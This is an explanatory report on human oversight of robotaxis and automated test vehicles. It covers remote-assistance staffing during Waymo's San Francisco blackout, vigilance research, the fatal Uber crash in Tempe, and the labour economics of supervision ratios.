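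A large fleet costs less to supervise because it has fewer spare agents relative to its workload, but this also leaves it more exposed if every vehicle suddenly needs more help. In the earlier table, the small fleet has seven agents for a workload of three, so requests can more than double before the staff are overloaded. The large fleet has 62 agents for a workload of 48, so a 30 per cent increase is enough to overload them.

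*Robust Fleet Sizing for Multi-UAV Inspection Missions under Synchronized Replacement Demand* (2026) describes the same weakness in fleets of inspection drones, where a pool of spare aircraft replaces those that need recovery. A planner can size the pool so that a spare is available for 99 per cent of individual requests. The paper argues that this does not make the whole mission reliable, because many requests may come at the same time. It therefore favours sizing the pool for the worst case rather than for a statistical average.

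*Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) discusses Goodall's estimate, based on queueing theory, that the United States would need 19,072 remote operators if automated systems did all the driving. If an emergency caused 147,000 vehicles to need a remote driver at once, there would be nearly eight vehicles for each operator.

A backlog can form quickly when many vehicles need help at once. Suppose Waymo's 70 agents take 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 140 a minute. If a city's traffic lights fail and Waymo's vehicles there send 294 requests a minute, the backlog grows by 154 every minute. The 30 seconds and the 294 requests are assumptions, as Waymo has published neither figure.

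The backlog would not grow forever, because a stopped vehicle sends no further requests. If 829 vehicles were on the road and each met a dark signal after every 2.8 minutes of driving, they would produce the 294 requests a minute. Once a queue had formed, the rate at which agents answered would determine how long each vehicle waited. Each would drive for 2.8 minutes, then stand for about 3.1 minutes until an agent answered. More than 400 vehicles would be standing still at any moment, many of them at intersections.

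### The San Francisco blackout

A blackout in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 tested this. A fire at a substation belonging to the utility PG&E cut power to nearly a third of the city, and traffic lights went dark across the area. The most detailed account of how the robotaxis behaved is Waymo's filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services (Waymo, 2026).

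Waymo's vehicles treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes they also ask a remote agent for confirmation and wait for the answer before crossing. Some lights had failed by noon, but the vehicles had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests began to far exceed their usual volume, and agents took longer to answer. Some vehicles stood at dark intersections, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m. and worked to park its vehicles or return them to their depots.

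At some point between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles drove in the affected area. They logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the commission's definition of a vehicle unable to proceed without outside help. In more than 96 per cent of these stops, the vehicle eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the vehicles in the rest. Waymo cautioned that the total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

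Some later accounts reported the number of stops as the number of vehicles. KQED wrote of more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, and SFCTA (2026), the county's transportation authority, wrote that over 1,500 had stalled. Waymo had only 829 vehicles in the area, so the average was nearly two long stops per vehicle.

These records also put a limit on the hypothetical 294 requests a minute. If demand had stayed that high from 5 p.m. until the suspension, and every vehicle had waited three minutes at each signal, there would have been more than 7,000 long stops in that hour. The real surge was therefore smaller or shorter, or agents answered faster, but it still overwhelmed them. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the firm's vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so most crossings evidently went well. But a vehicle waiting at an intersection holds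 up the traffic behind it, so even a small share of failures can block a street.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) identified 42 reported incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven of the 42 involved Waymo vehicles blocking public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. The agency believed that many more incidents went unrecorded because staff had put running the service ahead of filling in reports.

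Fire crews encountered stopped Waymo vehicles at least three times. One blocked traffic at the burning substation, and firefighters had to spend time moving it. Another fully blocked Grant Avenue while a fire engine was heading to a nearby fire. A third stopped an ambulance near Natoma and 7th Streets, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. The filing does not describe the patient's condition.

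Between about 3 p.m. and 8 p.m., city dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency services and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. According to SFCTA, Waymo said the surge in remote assistance requests had also slowed the hotline. A firm may plan separately for surges at its assistance desk and its hotline, but here one event overloaded both, and the hotline was how the city could report a blocked ambulance.

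The hotline had already failed during an emergency on 8 June 2025. Dispatchers called five times and spent 38 minutes on the line without an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text from the mayor, Daniel Lurie. Lurie stepped in again in December. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that he said he had called Waymo's chief executive and asked for the vehicles to leave the road immediately.

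Suspending the service did not clear the streets at once, and SFMTA received the most reports afterward, between 6 p.m. and 8 p.m. Vehicles heading to a parking place or depot probably still had to cross dark signals, and some of Waymo's own facilities had lost power that afternoon. Zoox told Markey that it would reduce the number of robotaxis available when its remote staff were stretched. The blackout suggests that a firm must do this early, since the vehicles still have to get off the road after the fleet has overwhelmed its agents.

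Waymo told KQED that its own roadside crews or tow trucks had retrieved 62 vehicles and that emergency workers had moved two more. The total of 64 matches the number the city calculated from Waymo's percentage, but the city documented at least four incidents in which emergency workers moved a vehicle.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the vehicles' software did not seem to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure". Waymo's timeline largely supports him. Lights had been dark for about five hours before the surge, and the firm took nearly another hour to suspend rides. It apparently had no alert that day for a sudden rise in requests about failed lights, and has since added one. But the software created the demand that management failed to control, because Waymo had designed its vehicles to wait for confirmation at signals they could usually cross without help.

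Legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, writing about the blackout for Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, considered several explanations. Waymo's agents might have lost contact with the vehicles, or the vehicles might have rejected all the agents' suggestions. He also pointed to inadequate systems for sorting, queueing and assigning requests for help, a weakness he had seen across the industry. Waymo's description of a backlog fits this last explanation best.

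### Fewer requests or more people

Waymo's main remedy is to reduce demand for remote assistance. It can now mark a region as having a blackout, which its vehicles take into account at dark traffic signals. Chinmay Jain, its director of product management, told city supervisors that in such an outage the vehicles "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026).

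If the vehicles stop sending the requests, Waymo needs no extra agents, which is far cheaper than hiring for the peak. At 294 requests a minute, each taking 30 seconds, the square-root rule calls for about 171 agents, two and a half times Waymo's usual number. Most of them would have nothing to do on an ordinary day.

The saving also removes a human check. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmations out of caution in its early deployment and was now adapting them to its larger scale. If vehicles cross dark signals as safely without confirmation as with it, the check added only delay. The 7,000 crossings don't show whether they do, because Waymo did not separate the crossings an agent confirmed from those a vehicle made unaided.

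The remedy also depends on Waymo recognising the emergency and marking the right area. It should work for another blackout, but it would help less after an earthquake that also blocked roads with rubble and cut mobile phone networks. Each vehicle might then face a different obstacle and have no connection to an agent. SFMTA warned of a major earthquake and asked the commission to require emergency plans that grow with a firm's fleet, along with joint exercises to test them. Tying the plans to fleet size makes sense because doubling the fleet in one city roughly doubles the requests that a citywide failure can produce, even if the everyday supervision ratio improves.

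Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response programme, told a city hearing on 2 March 2026 that the firm had improved its staffing for major incidents, but he could not say how many people it had added. Jain said that Waymo forecasts requests in detail and can make more agents available to match. That system did not keep up with requests on the day of the blackout. SFCTA recorded that Waymo also declined to disclose its ratio of remote operators to vehicles or when it would have the capacity to respond faster.

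The firm has given its hotline staff more training and created a system for prioritising problems. Prioritising can help even without extra staff, because an agent can release a vehicle blocking an ambulance before one waiting in an empty side street, but only if the centre knows which vehicle is blocking the ambulance. The city's emergency and fire departments wanted Waymo to connect their "avoid the area" notices directly to its software, so that vehicles would stay away from emergency scenes without anyone phoning. Cooper would not commit to this at the hearing.

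A California law passed in 2024 requires operators, from July 2026, to let emergency workers reach a person on their hotline within 30 seconds. Waymo must therefore staff the hotline for peak call volume, regardless of how many vehicles each agent can serve at quiet times. Myrna Melgar, who chaired the hearing, told KQED that Waymo's support infrastructure was "adequate for the day-to-day" but not for a disaster.

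## What a human watcher can catch

During the San Francisco blackout, remote agents learned from each request which vehicle needed help. Safety drivers, safety monitors and remote monitors get no such prompt. They have to notice a problem themselves, perhaps after hours without having to intervene, and act in time to prevent a crash. Psychologists have studied this kind of work since the Second World War, with discouraging results.

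### Why watching is hard

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers who see factory or cockpit operators as unreliable, and try to eliminate them, still leave them every task that the designers cannot work out how to automate. Operators must watch for faults and take over when one occurs, but they get little practice at taking over because the automation does the routine work that used to keep their skills fresh.

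Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something that rarely changes. She drew on the work of Norman Mackworth, who studied the problem for the Royal Air Force because radar operators were missing targets. Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer that moved one small step each second around a blank dial, and to press a key whenever it made a double jump. There were 12 double jumps in each half-hour of a two-hour session. The observers missed about 15 per cent of them in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each later half-hour.

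These observers were trying to pay attention, but people can also watch a system less closely because it has been working well, which is called automation complacency. In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested this with a simulated cockpit. Participants handled two tasks manually while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and occasionally missed a fault. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, people caught only about a third of the faults it missed. When its reliability alternated between high and low, they caught about four-fifths. People whose only task was to watch the gauges caught nearly all of them, so the other tasks contributed to the missed faults, as did trust in the automation.

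A watcher can also lose track of the situation. Operators carry a mental picture of what a process is doing and what it is likely to do next. Bainbridge noted that some came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to build this picture. Someone who has to act at once has very little information to go on. A remote agent is in that position all day, opening requests from unfamiliar streets.

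Taking control back from an automated system takes time. In 2017, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton put 26 drivers in a simulator at motorway speed and asked them to resume control when there was no emergency. The drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds. Reading while the car drove itself added about a second and a half to the median. These drivers were told when to take over, whereas a safety driver may first have to notice a problem.

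Bainbridge recommended alarms for rare events but warned that someone must then notice when an alarm fails. She thought faults that become dangerous within a few seconds required a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process. Many road hazards also become dangerous within a few seconds.

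### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car with a television programme streaming on her phone. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data and cameras.

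Uber's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 350 feet away. It classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. It did not identify an imminent collision until 1.2 seconds before the impact.

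Even then the car did not brake hard. Uber worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, so it had programmed a one-second pause in which the software checked the hazard and the safety driver could take over. The car gave the driver no audible warning when the pause began. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the crash altogether. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. In Tempe the alert came 0.2 seconds before the impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

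The car, a Volvo XC90, had its own emergency braking, but Uber disabled it whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path. Its system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the results are probably somewhat optimistic, but they suggest that Uber had switched off a useful protection.

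This left Vasquez as the main safeguard. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards her phone. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up one second before it. Investigators calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin braking in time to avoid her.

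The NTSB called this distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times with the software driving, so she may well have come to trust it. But her phone had been streaming since 9:16 p.m., about three minutes before the car reached a public road, so her lapse was unlike that of Mackworth's observers, whose attention faded as they watched.

Uber's cars were struggling to meet a target of 13 miles between interventions by the safety driver, according to a Business Insider summary of reporting by The New York Times. At 25 miles per hour, that target means about one intervention every half-hour, which is a poor record for the software but still leaves the driver with long stretches in which nothing happens.

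About 19 minutes before the crash, the system sounded an alert because it was disengaging, and Vasquez took control three seconds later. Her response supports Bainbridge's advice about alarms. It also suggests that an alert at the start of the one-second pause would have come too late for her, since only 1.2 seconds remained before the crash.

### Checks that Uber rarely made

Uber banned drivers from using hand-held phones in its test cars. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* describes posters with the same message beside the drivers' lounge in Tempe. Each car had a camera facing the driver, so supervisors could have checked whether drivers obeyed.

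Uber seldom reviewed the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it identified 18 drivers through these reviews who had broken the phone rule. It dismissed nine and retrained the others. With so few checks, the true number was probably higher. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed recordings of Vasquez before the crash, and Uber had given her an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

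The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the software because she was distracted by her phone. It found that Uber contributed through inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its drivers and a lack of measures against complacency, all of which it attributed to a poor safety culture. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

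### From two people to one

When Vasquez began training in June 2017, every Uber test car carried two people. One sat in the driver's seat and watched the road, while the other sat beside them with a laptop, following the car's path and recording anything unusual. In September and October, Uber merged the two jobs. It told the NTSB that the change allowed it to put more test vehicles on the road, and that a new tablet had made the recording simple enough for one person to do both.

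Route Fifty's *Uber Has Terminated Its Self-driving Car Operators In Pittsburgh* (2018) includes two further reasons for using a single driver, which a person familiar with the matter gave Quartz. Uber had presented the single driver as a step between two people and none, and had also admitted that it was cutting costs. Its Pittsburgh drivers earned $24 an hour plus benefits.

The NTSB accepted that the tablet had simplified the work. But the remaining driver now had to look away from the road to use it, and had no colleague who might spot a hazard or remind them to pay attention. The 1993 cockpit experiment also suggests that extra tasks make monitoring worse, since people caught far more faults when watching was their only task. Other firms were more cautious. Cruise, for example, used two people in each test car (Fortune, 2019).

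Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving unit, asked the company to bring back the second person. Corbett (2018), in *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager*, reported that he sent an 890-word warning to executives and lawyers days before the crash. According to Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018), Miller complained of poor behaviour by safety drivers and of accidents "nearly every other day". Uber's records list only 37 crashes and incidents in automated mode over about 18 months, roughly one every two weeks. Miller may also have counted minor damage or crashes while people were driving, and his staffing proposal does not depend on the exact rate.

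### Deadlines at Uber

Uber was under commercial pressure at the time. Fortune (2018), citing The New York Times, reported that the company had planned to launch a self-driving service in Arizona by December 2018. The trade site Autofile, also citing the newspaper, described mounting pressure to meet that deadline. Managers also wanted to give Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, a faultless ride when he visited in April.

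Business Insider interviewed seven current and former employees and saw internal documents. In November 2017, a product document set a limit of one "bad experience" per ride for a large demonstration at the end of the following year. Two days after the document went out, engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's emergency manoeuvres. They said sudden braking or swerving could endanger other drivers if the safety driver did not take over. One employee pointed out that gentler responses might also make the ride smoother. The timing is suggestive, but the email does not show that the demonstration prompted the decision.

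The evidence on staffing is more about mileage than any particular date. Business Insider reported in *Uber removed the second backup driver from its self-driving cars* that using one person per car helped Uber double the miles it could log with a pair of drivers. In another article, Business Insider reported that Eric Meyhofer, who led the unit, wanted to show Khosrowshahi impressive figures, including miles driven. Some employees also received bonuses for reaching milestones quickly. Uber said the bonuses had covered only a few people and that it had ended them.

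Uber merged the two jobs before the November document, so that document cannot have caused the change. The December launch target might have contributed, but this is an inference. The NTSB recorded that Uber wanted to run more test vehicles and criticised it for removing the second person, but did not link the removal to a commercial deadline.

### Does a poor watcher add anything?

The research on attention can also serve as an argument for removing safety drivers. If people are poor watchers, a watcher adds little, and the firm may as well take them out. This argument depends on four claims:

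- People often miss the failures of a system that usually works.
- A watcher who misses many failures prevents few crashes.
- No affordable change would make the watcher much better.
- The watcher does nothing else of value.

There is good evidence that human watchers miss many failures, but that is different from missing nearly all of them. Mackworth's observers were still catching almost three-quarters of the double jumps at the end of two hours. Even Vasquez was looking away from her phone for about two-thirds of the drive, although she wasn't necessarily paying attention to the road.

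The number of crashes a watcher prevents also depends on how often the software makes dangerous mistakes. Suppose it makes 100 in a million miles and a mediocre safety driver corrects 60 of them. Removing the driver raises the number of uncorrected mistakes from 40 to 100. If the software makes only one such mistake in a million miles, the same driver corrects 0.6 on average, and probably less because their attention will have declined. The argument for removing the driver therefore becomes stronger as the software improves, and a firm making it needs evidence about the software as well as the driver's weaknesses.

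A better argument against relying on watchers is that their presence can make engineers less careful. Uber's engineers justified suppressing emergency manoeuvres partly because a safety driver was there to act. If Uber had removed Vasquez without changing the software, Herzberg would have had even less protection. Uber needed to fix the software's dependence on her. It later allowed hard braking even when this could only soften an impact, and kept Volvo's emergency system on while Uber's own software was driving.

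### Making watchers better

Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with changes that are relevant to the claim that watchers cannot improve. The table lists its rules before and after the crash, according to the NTSB. The last column gives a judgement about whether each change would have helped in Tempe.

| | Before the crash | From December 2018 | Would it have helped in Tempe? |
|---|---|---|---|
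| People in the car | One | Two, with the passenger also watching the road | Probably; a colleague could have seen the phone |
| Time in the driver's seat | Up to 10 hours; break after 4.5 hours at most | 4 hours per shift; break after 2 | Probably not; Vasquez had been driving for about 45 minutes |
| Attention checks | Occasional review of recordings | A chime after several seconds of looking away, and a report to a supervisor | Probably; one look lasted 26.5 seconds |
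| Top test speed | 45 miles per hour | 25 miles per hour | Probably; a slower car needs less distance to stop |

A second person helps most if the two people fail at different times. If each misses 30 per cent of hazards and their lapses are unrelated, they will both miss the same hazard 9 per cent of the time. In practice the figure will be higher, since two people who trust the same software may relax together or distract each other. Before Uber merged the two jobs, the second person spent much of the time on a laptop. Restoring that arrangement would have helped less than the later one, in which the passenger's job includes watching the road.

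Shorter shifts address tiredness and fading attention. Uber's new limit of two hours before a break is still four times the half-hour that Bainbridge thought people could manage. Mackworth found that alternating half-hour spells of watching and rest largely prevented the decline in attention, which is practical if two people can swap seats. Swapping is easier in a remote centre than in a car, though some centres schedule 12-hour shifts.

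A camera that detects where a driver is looking is cheaper than a second employee and would have caught Vasquez looking away from the road long before the crash. But a driver can look at the road without taking it in. Bainbridge described a similar weakness in the older remedy of making operators log instrument readings, since they could write down the numbers without noticing what they were.

The obvious remedy for remote monitors is to give each person fewer vehicles. Suppose a monitor checks ten video feeds in turn for two seconds each, returning to each one every 20 seconds. If a hazard is visible for four seconds before it is too late to act, the monitor will glance at the right feed in time in no more than 30 per cent of cases, even with perfect attention. With three feeds, the monitor would always catch at least a glimpse. With 40 vehicles, the figure reported for WeRide, the share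 would be under 8 per cent. Remote staff at such ratios can answer requests, but they cannot be expected to prevent crashes by watching.

Human watchers are also useful because they can adapt. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a response to Bainbridge's tradition, argues that specialists too often treat variation in how people work as a fault to control, even though few of their own remedies would work without people's ability to adapt. In one of Uber's earlier incidents, for example, an oncoming car entered the test vehicle's lane, and the safety driver took control, steered away and hit a parked car. Uber recorded this as a crash, although the driver may have prevented a much worse one.

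### Who takes the blame

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, according to TechYes' *Uber self driving crash fatal arizona update*, which reproduces coverage from The Verge. In 2019, a county prosecutor had found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. In 2023, Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

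In several accidents involving automation, the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish found that the nearest human operator took the blame for a failure, even if they had limited control over the system. She calls this pattern a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of an impact to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator protects the reputation of the technology and of the firm that built it. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and left the pilots to handle a situation they struggled to understand.

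Vasquez fits the description only in part. She had more control than the description implies, because an attentive driver could probably have avoided Herzberg and she chose to stream a programme while working. It was reasonable to hold her responsible. But the NTSB also criticised Uber for limiting the car's braking, removing Vasquez's colleague and failing to check on its drivers. Nobody else faced criminal charges, and an employee told Business Insider that people inside the company "were blaming everything on her".

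Elish's idea complicates the commercial case for removing people, because a firm that takes the last person out of a car saves wages but also loses someone who might have taken the blame for a crash. A firm could have a reason to keep a watcher who catches very little, though there is no evidence that Uber kept its safety drivers for this reason. Once the car is empty, the nearest human may be a remote agent, like the one in Michigan who gave a Waymo vehicle the wrong answer about a school bus.

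## What removing a person saves

A firm that takes the last person out of a car may lose someone to blame for a crash, but it saves that person's wages. A short formula gives the cost of oversight, and so the size of the saving:

oversight cost per mile = hourly cost of a worker ÷ (vehicles per worker × miles per vehicle-hour)

The hourly cost covers pay, benefits, supervision and equipment. Vehicles per worker is the supervision ratio. Miles per vehicle-hour is the average distance a vehicle covers in an hour, and it must include parked time if the ratio counts parked vehicles.

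The figures in Waymo's February letter to Markey are enough to estimate what its agents cost. About 70 agents are on duty at all times, which adds up to 11,760 hours of work a week. The fleet drives about four million miles a week, so each mile takes about 10.6 seconds of paid work. At an assumed $30 an hour, that comes to about 9 cents a mile, or 88 cents for each of Waymo's 400,000 weekly paid trips.

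Uber paid its Pittsburgh safety drivers $24 an hour plus benefits in 2018, so $30 an hour is plausible for an American worker. It is probably too high for Waymo's average, because half of its agents work in the Philippines. If those agents cost $10 an hour, the average falls to $20 an hour and the cost to 6 cents a mile.

Parked cars don't need safety drivers, so the firm could pay them only for the time vehicles are moving. If vehicles average 15 miles an hour during that time, oversight costs $2 a mile. Keeping one person on duty for every vehicle at every hour would cost about $3.78 a mile, because Waymo's 3,000 vehicles average only 7.9 miles an hour over the whole week. The agents' cost of 9 cents a mile is the same in both cases, since it depends only on their total hours and the fleet's total miles.

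The table shows the cost per mile at different ratios, wages and rates of use.

| Vehicles per worker | $30 an hour, 7.9 miles per vehicle-hour | $20 an hour, 7.9 miles per vehicle-hour | $30 an hour, 15 miles per vehicle-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3.78 | $2.52 | $2.00 |
| 10 | $0.38 | $0.25 | $0.20 |
| 20 | $0.19 | $0.13 | $0.10 |
| 43 | $0.09 | $0.06 | $0.05 |

### Why the early reductions save most

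At $30 per worker-hour and 7.9 miles per vehicle-hour, going from one vehicle per worker to ten saves $3.40 a mile. Going from ten to 20 saves 19 cents, and going from 20 to 43 saves about 10 cents. Removing the remaining workers would save only the last 9 cents. Each doubling of the ratio halves the remaining labor cost, so the next doubling saves half as much.

WeRide's reported rise from 10 vehicles per operator to 40 therefore saves about a twelfth as much per mile as the earlier step from one vehicle per worker to ten, whatever the wage.

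A firm that has reached Waymo's ratio can save as much by paying less per hour as by improving its software. Cutting the average hourly cost from $30 to $20 saves 3 cents a mile, the same as raising the ratio from 43 to about 64. This gives the firm a reason to hire abroad even if its vehicles need as much help as before.

Busier vehicles also spread the cost of an operator over more orders. WeRide's *WRD 3.0 Becomes China’s First Four-Time Urban Intelligent Driving Champion* (2026) reports an average of more than 17 orders per vehicle a day in the first quarter, and 28 in peak periods. If one operator position, staffed around the clock, covers 40 vehicles, each vehicle uses 36 minutes of operator time a day. That is about two minutes per order at 17 orders and 1.3 minutes at 28. But a vehicle that drives further also meets more blocked lanes and sends more requests, so WeRide gets the full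 saving only if its operators had time to spare.

Trucks have a lower labor cost per mile than robotaxis because they cover more miles in an hour. At 60 miles per hour, a worker paid $30 an hour in every cab costs 50 cents a mile, and one remote worker for every ten moving trucks costs 5 cents. The saving of 45 cents a mile is much smaller than a robotaxi firm's, but a driverless truck can also keep going when a human driver would have to sleep. Aurora staffs its remote desk day and night for this reason, and the extra hours on the road may be worth as much to a freight company as the saved wages.

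### Whether the last few cents matter

In 2023, Cruise CEO Kyle Vogt wrote that remote sessions already took up so little of the vehicles' time that there was not "a huge cost benefit to optimizing much further", according to Teslarati's *Cruise CEO explains robotaxi fleet’s human remote assistance system*. He added that human review was useful in some situations.

Cruise had one assistant for every 15 to 20 vehicles on the road. If each assistant cost $30 an hour and each vehicle averaged 15 miles per hour, the assistants cost between 10 and 13 cents a mile, which is the most Cruise could have saved by dismissing them all. Vogt had a reason to play down the value of reducing his vehicles' need for help, because he was answering claims that they were not really autonomous, but the arithmetic supports his view that the value was small.

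Vogt's argument weakens if the other costs of running a robotaxi fall. Teslarati also reported a forecast by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, that the Cybercab, its purpose-built robotaxi, would cost about 20 cents a mile to operate. Remote assistance at 9 cents a mile would be nearly half of that. To cut it to 2 cents with workers who cost $30 an hour and vehicles averaging 15 miles per hour, Tesla would need 100 moving vehicles per worker. No fleet has shown it can meet Musk's target, but a company that plans around it has to care about savings that Vogt could ignore.

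Scale also makes small savings large enough for a manager to notice. Nine cents a mile adds up to about $18 million a year for Waymo. By comparison, one safety driver in every moving vehicle would cost more than $400 million.

### The work that remains

Waymo told Markey that its remote agents are a "relatively small portion" of the staff who support its fleet. The others include mechanics, electricians who maintain the chargers, people who prepare vehicles for passengers, security guards and depot managers. Waymo also employs professional drivers to validate its technology. Waymo had an incentive to stress these local jobs, because Markey had asked about its overseas agents, but its claim that remote agents are a small share of the staff is easy to believe.

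Waymo's 11,760 agent hours a week equal 294 full-time jobs at 40 hours each, or about one for every ten vehicles. If Waymo needs more than one full-time cleaner, charging attendant or mechanic for every ten vehicles, at the same hourly cost, this physical work already costs more than remote assistance.

The cost could be much higher at the staffing level the New York Times reported for Cruise, about 1.5 workers per vehicle. At $30 an hour and 40 hours a week, those workers would cost $1,800 per vehicle each week, or $1.35 a mile over the 1,333 miles a Waymo vehicle averages weekly. That is about 15 times the cost of Waymo's remote agents. Cruise had a small fleet, and a larger firm should need fewer workers per vehicle. But even one full-time support worker for every five vehicles would cost 18 cents a mile, twice as much as Waymo's remote agents.

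This labour reduces the saving more when a driverless robotaxi is compared with an ordinary taxi than when it is compared with a robotaxi that has a safety driver. A firm testing with safety drivers already pays for depots and cleaners, so it saves almost all of the driver's wage when it removes the driver. An ordinary taxi driver may also refuel the car, clean up after a passenger and notice a phone left on the seat, and a robotaxi firm competing with ordinary taxis has to pay other people to do those jobs.

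Unlike remote assistance, cleaning and charging don't become cheaper per vehicle as a fleet grows. Twice as many dirty vehicles need roughly twice as much cleaning. Roadside crews are also limited by distance, since even an idle crew in Phoenix cannot recover a vehicle in San Francisco.

Some operators leave the vehicle but stay with the firm. Interiano told Markey that Aurora had retrained some of its vehicle operators, who hold commercial driving licences, as remote assistance specialists. They can receive bonuses, company shares and benefits, so they may cost more than their basic wage suggests. Moving one of them from a cab to a desk saves little until that person can support several trucks.

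### Stranded vehicles and crashes

Cutting remote staff saves money only if the savings exceed the cost of whatever goes wrong as a result. Suppose a recovery costs a firm $300 for the crew, the tow and a refund to the passenger. Going from 20 vehicles per worker to 43 saves 10 cents a mile, which would pay for one extra recovery every 3,000 miles. At Waymo's mileage, the saving would disappear only if each vehicle needed an extra recovery about every 16 days, so recovery costs alone will not stop a firm from cutting its remote staff.

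During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's own crews and tow trucks retrieved 62 vehicles. At $300 each, that comes to less than $19,000, plus the fares Waymo lost that evening. Handling the hypothetical surge of 294 requests a minute with permanent staff would take about 101 agents on top of the usual 70. The extra agents would cost around $26 million a year, or $1.27 per trip, though on-call staff would be cheaper.

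The firm does not pay for most of the harm. Waymo, for example, did not pay for a 40-minute ambulance delay or for the delays to public transport. A firm that compares only its own costs will therefore employ fewer people for emergencies than the city would want, even if it calculates those costs honestly.

Replacing a safety driver in every moving vehicle with Waymo's present staffing saves about $1.91 a mile. If a very serious crash costs a firm $10 million in compensation and legal fees, that saving would pay for one every 5.2 million miles, a distance Waymo's fleet covers in about nine days. No regulator would tolerate crashes that frequent. The threat of losing permission to operate is therefore a much stronger deterrent to removing safety drivers too early than compensation, which is a weak one.

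One of Cruise's robotaxis ran over and dragged a pedestrian whom a human-driven car had already hit. California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permit, and the company later paused its whole fleet. A paused fleet earns no fares to cover its costs, so one crash can wipe out the savings from every vehicle. Reducing a remote team from one worker per 20 vehicles to one per 43 offers a much smaller reward for a similar risk. One extra $10 million crash every 100 million miles, or about every six months at Waymo's mileage, would cancel a saving of 10 cents a mile.

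Insurance prices give some outside evidence about the cost of crashes. wallstreet-online's *75 % mehr Umsatz* reported in November 2026 that premiums for Pony.ai's seventh-generation robotaxis had fallen by 19 per cent. Insurers may expect fewer or cheaper claims, although an operator with a bigger fleet can also negotiate a better price. Ordinary liability cover would not replace the income lost if a regulator took a fleet off the road.

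### Profit per vehicle

Pony.ai and WeRide both say that their vehicles can break even on unit economics, which usually means that a vehicle's income matches the cost of owning and running it, not counting company-wide expenses such as research.

In *Global Expansion Accelerates* (2025), WeRide reported that it had obtained a permit for fully driverless commercial rides in Abu Dhabi, "enabling unit economics breakeven of its fleet". Barchart's *This Under-$10 Stock Just Reported a 700% Surge in Robotaxi Revenue* put the breakeven threshold at 12 trips a day, about what each vehicle was completing in a 12-hour shift.

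The formula helps explain why the permit mattered. At twelve trips in 12 hours, a person in the vehicle spends an hour on each trip. WeRide's finance chief said a robotaxi making 25 trips a day could bring in over $90,000 a year, or about $10 a trip. If fares in Abu Dhabi are similar, an onboard worker who cost $10 an hour would use up the whole fare. A remote worker serving three vehicles, the ratio reported for Saudi Arabia, would spend 20 minutes per trip, and one serving 40 would spend a minute and a half. Most of the saving therefore comes from moving the person out of the vehicle, even if each remote worker serves only three vehicles.

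It is less clear who keeps the money. Outside China, WeRide sells vehicles to partners and takes licence fees and a share of the fares. Barchart reported that a 30 per cent share would bring WeRide about $30,000 a year per vehicle and a 70 per cent share about $60,000. WeRide might break even on a vehicle while the partner that owns it loses money, depending on who pays for remote staff, cleaning and repairs.

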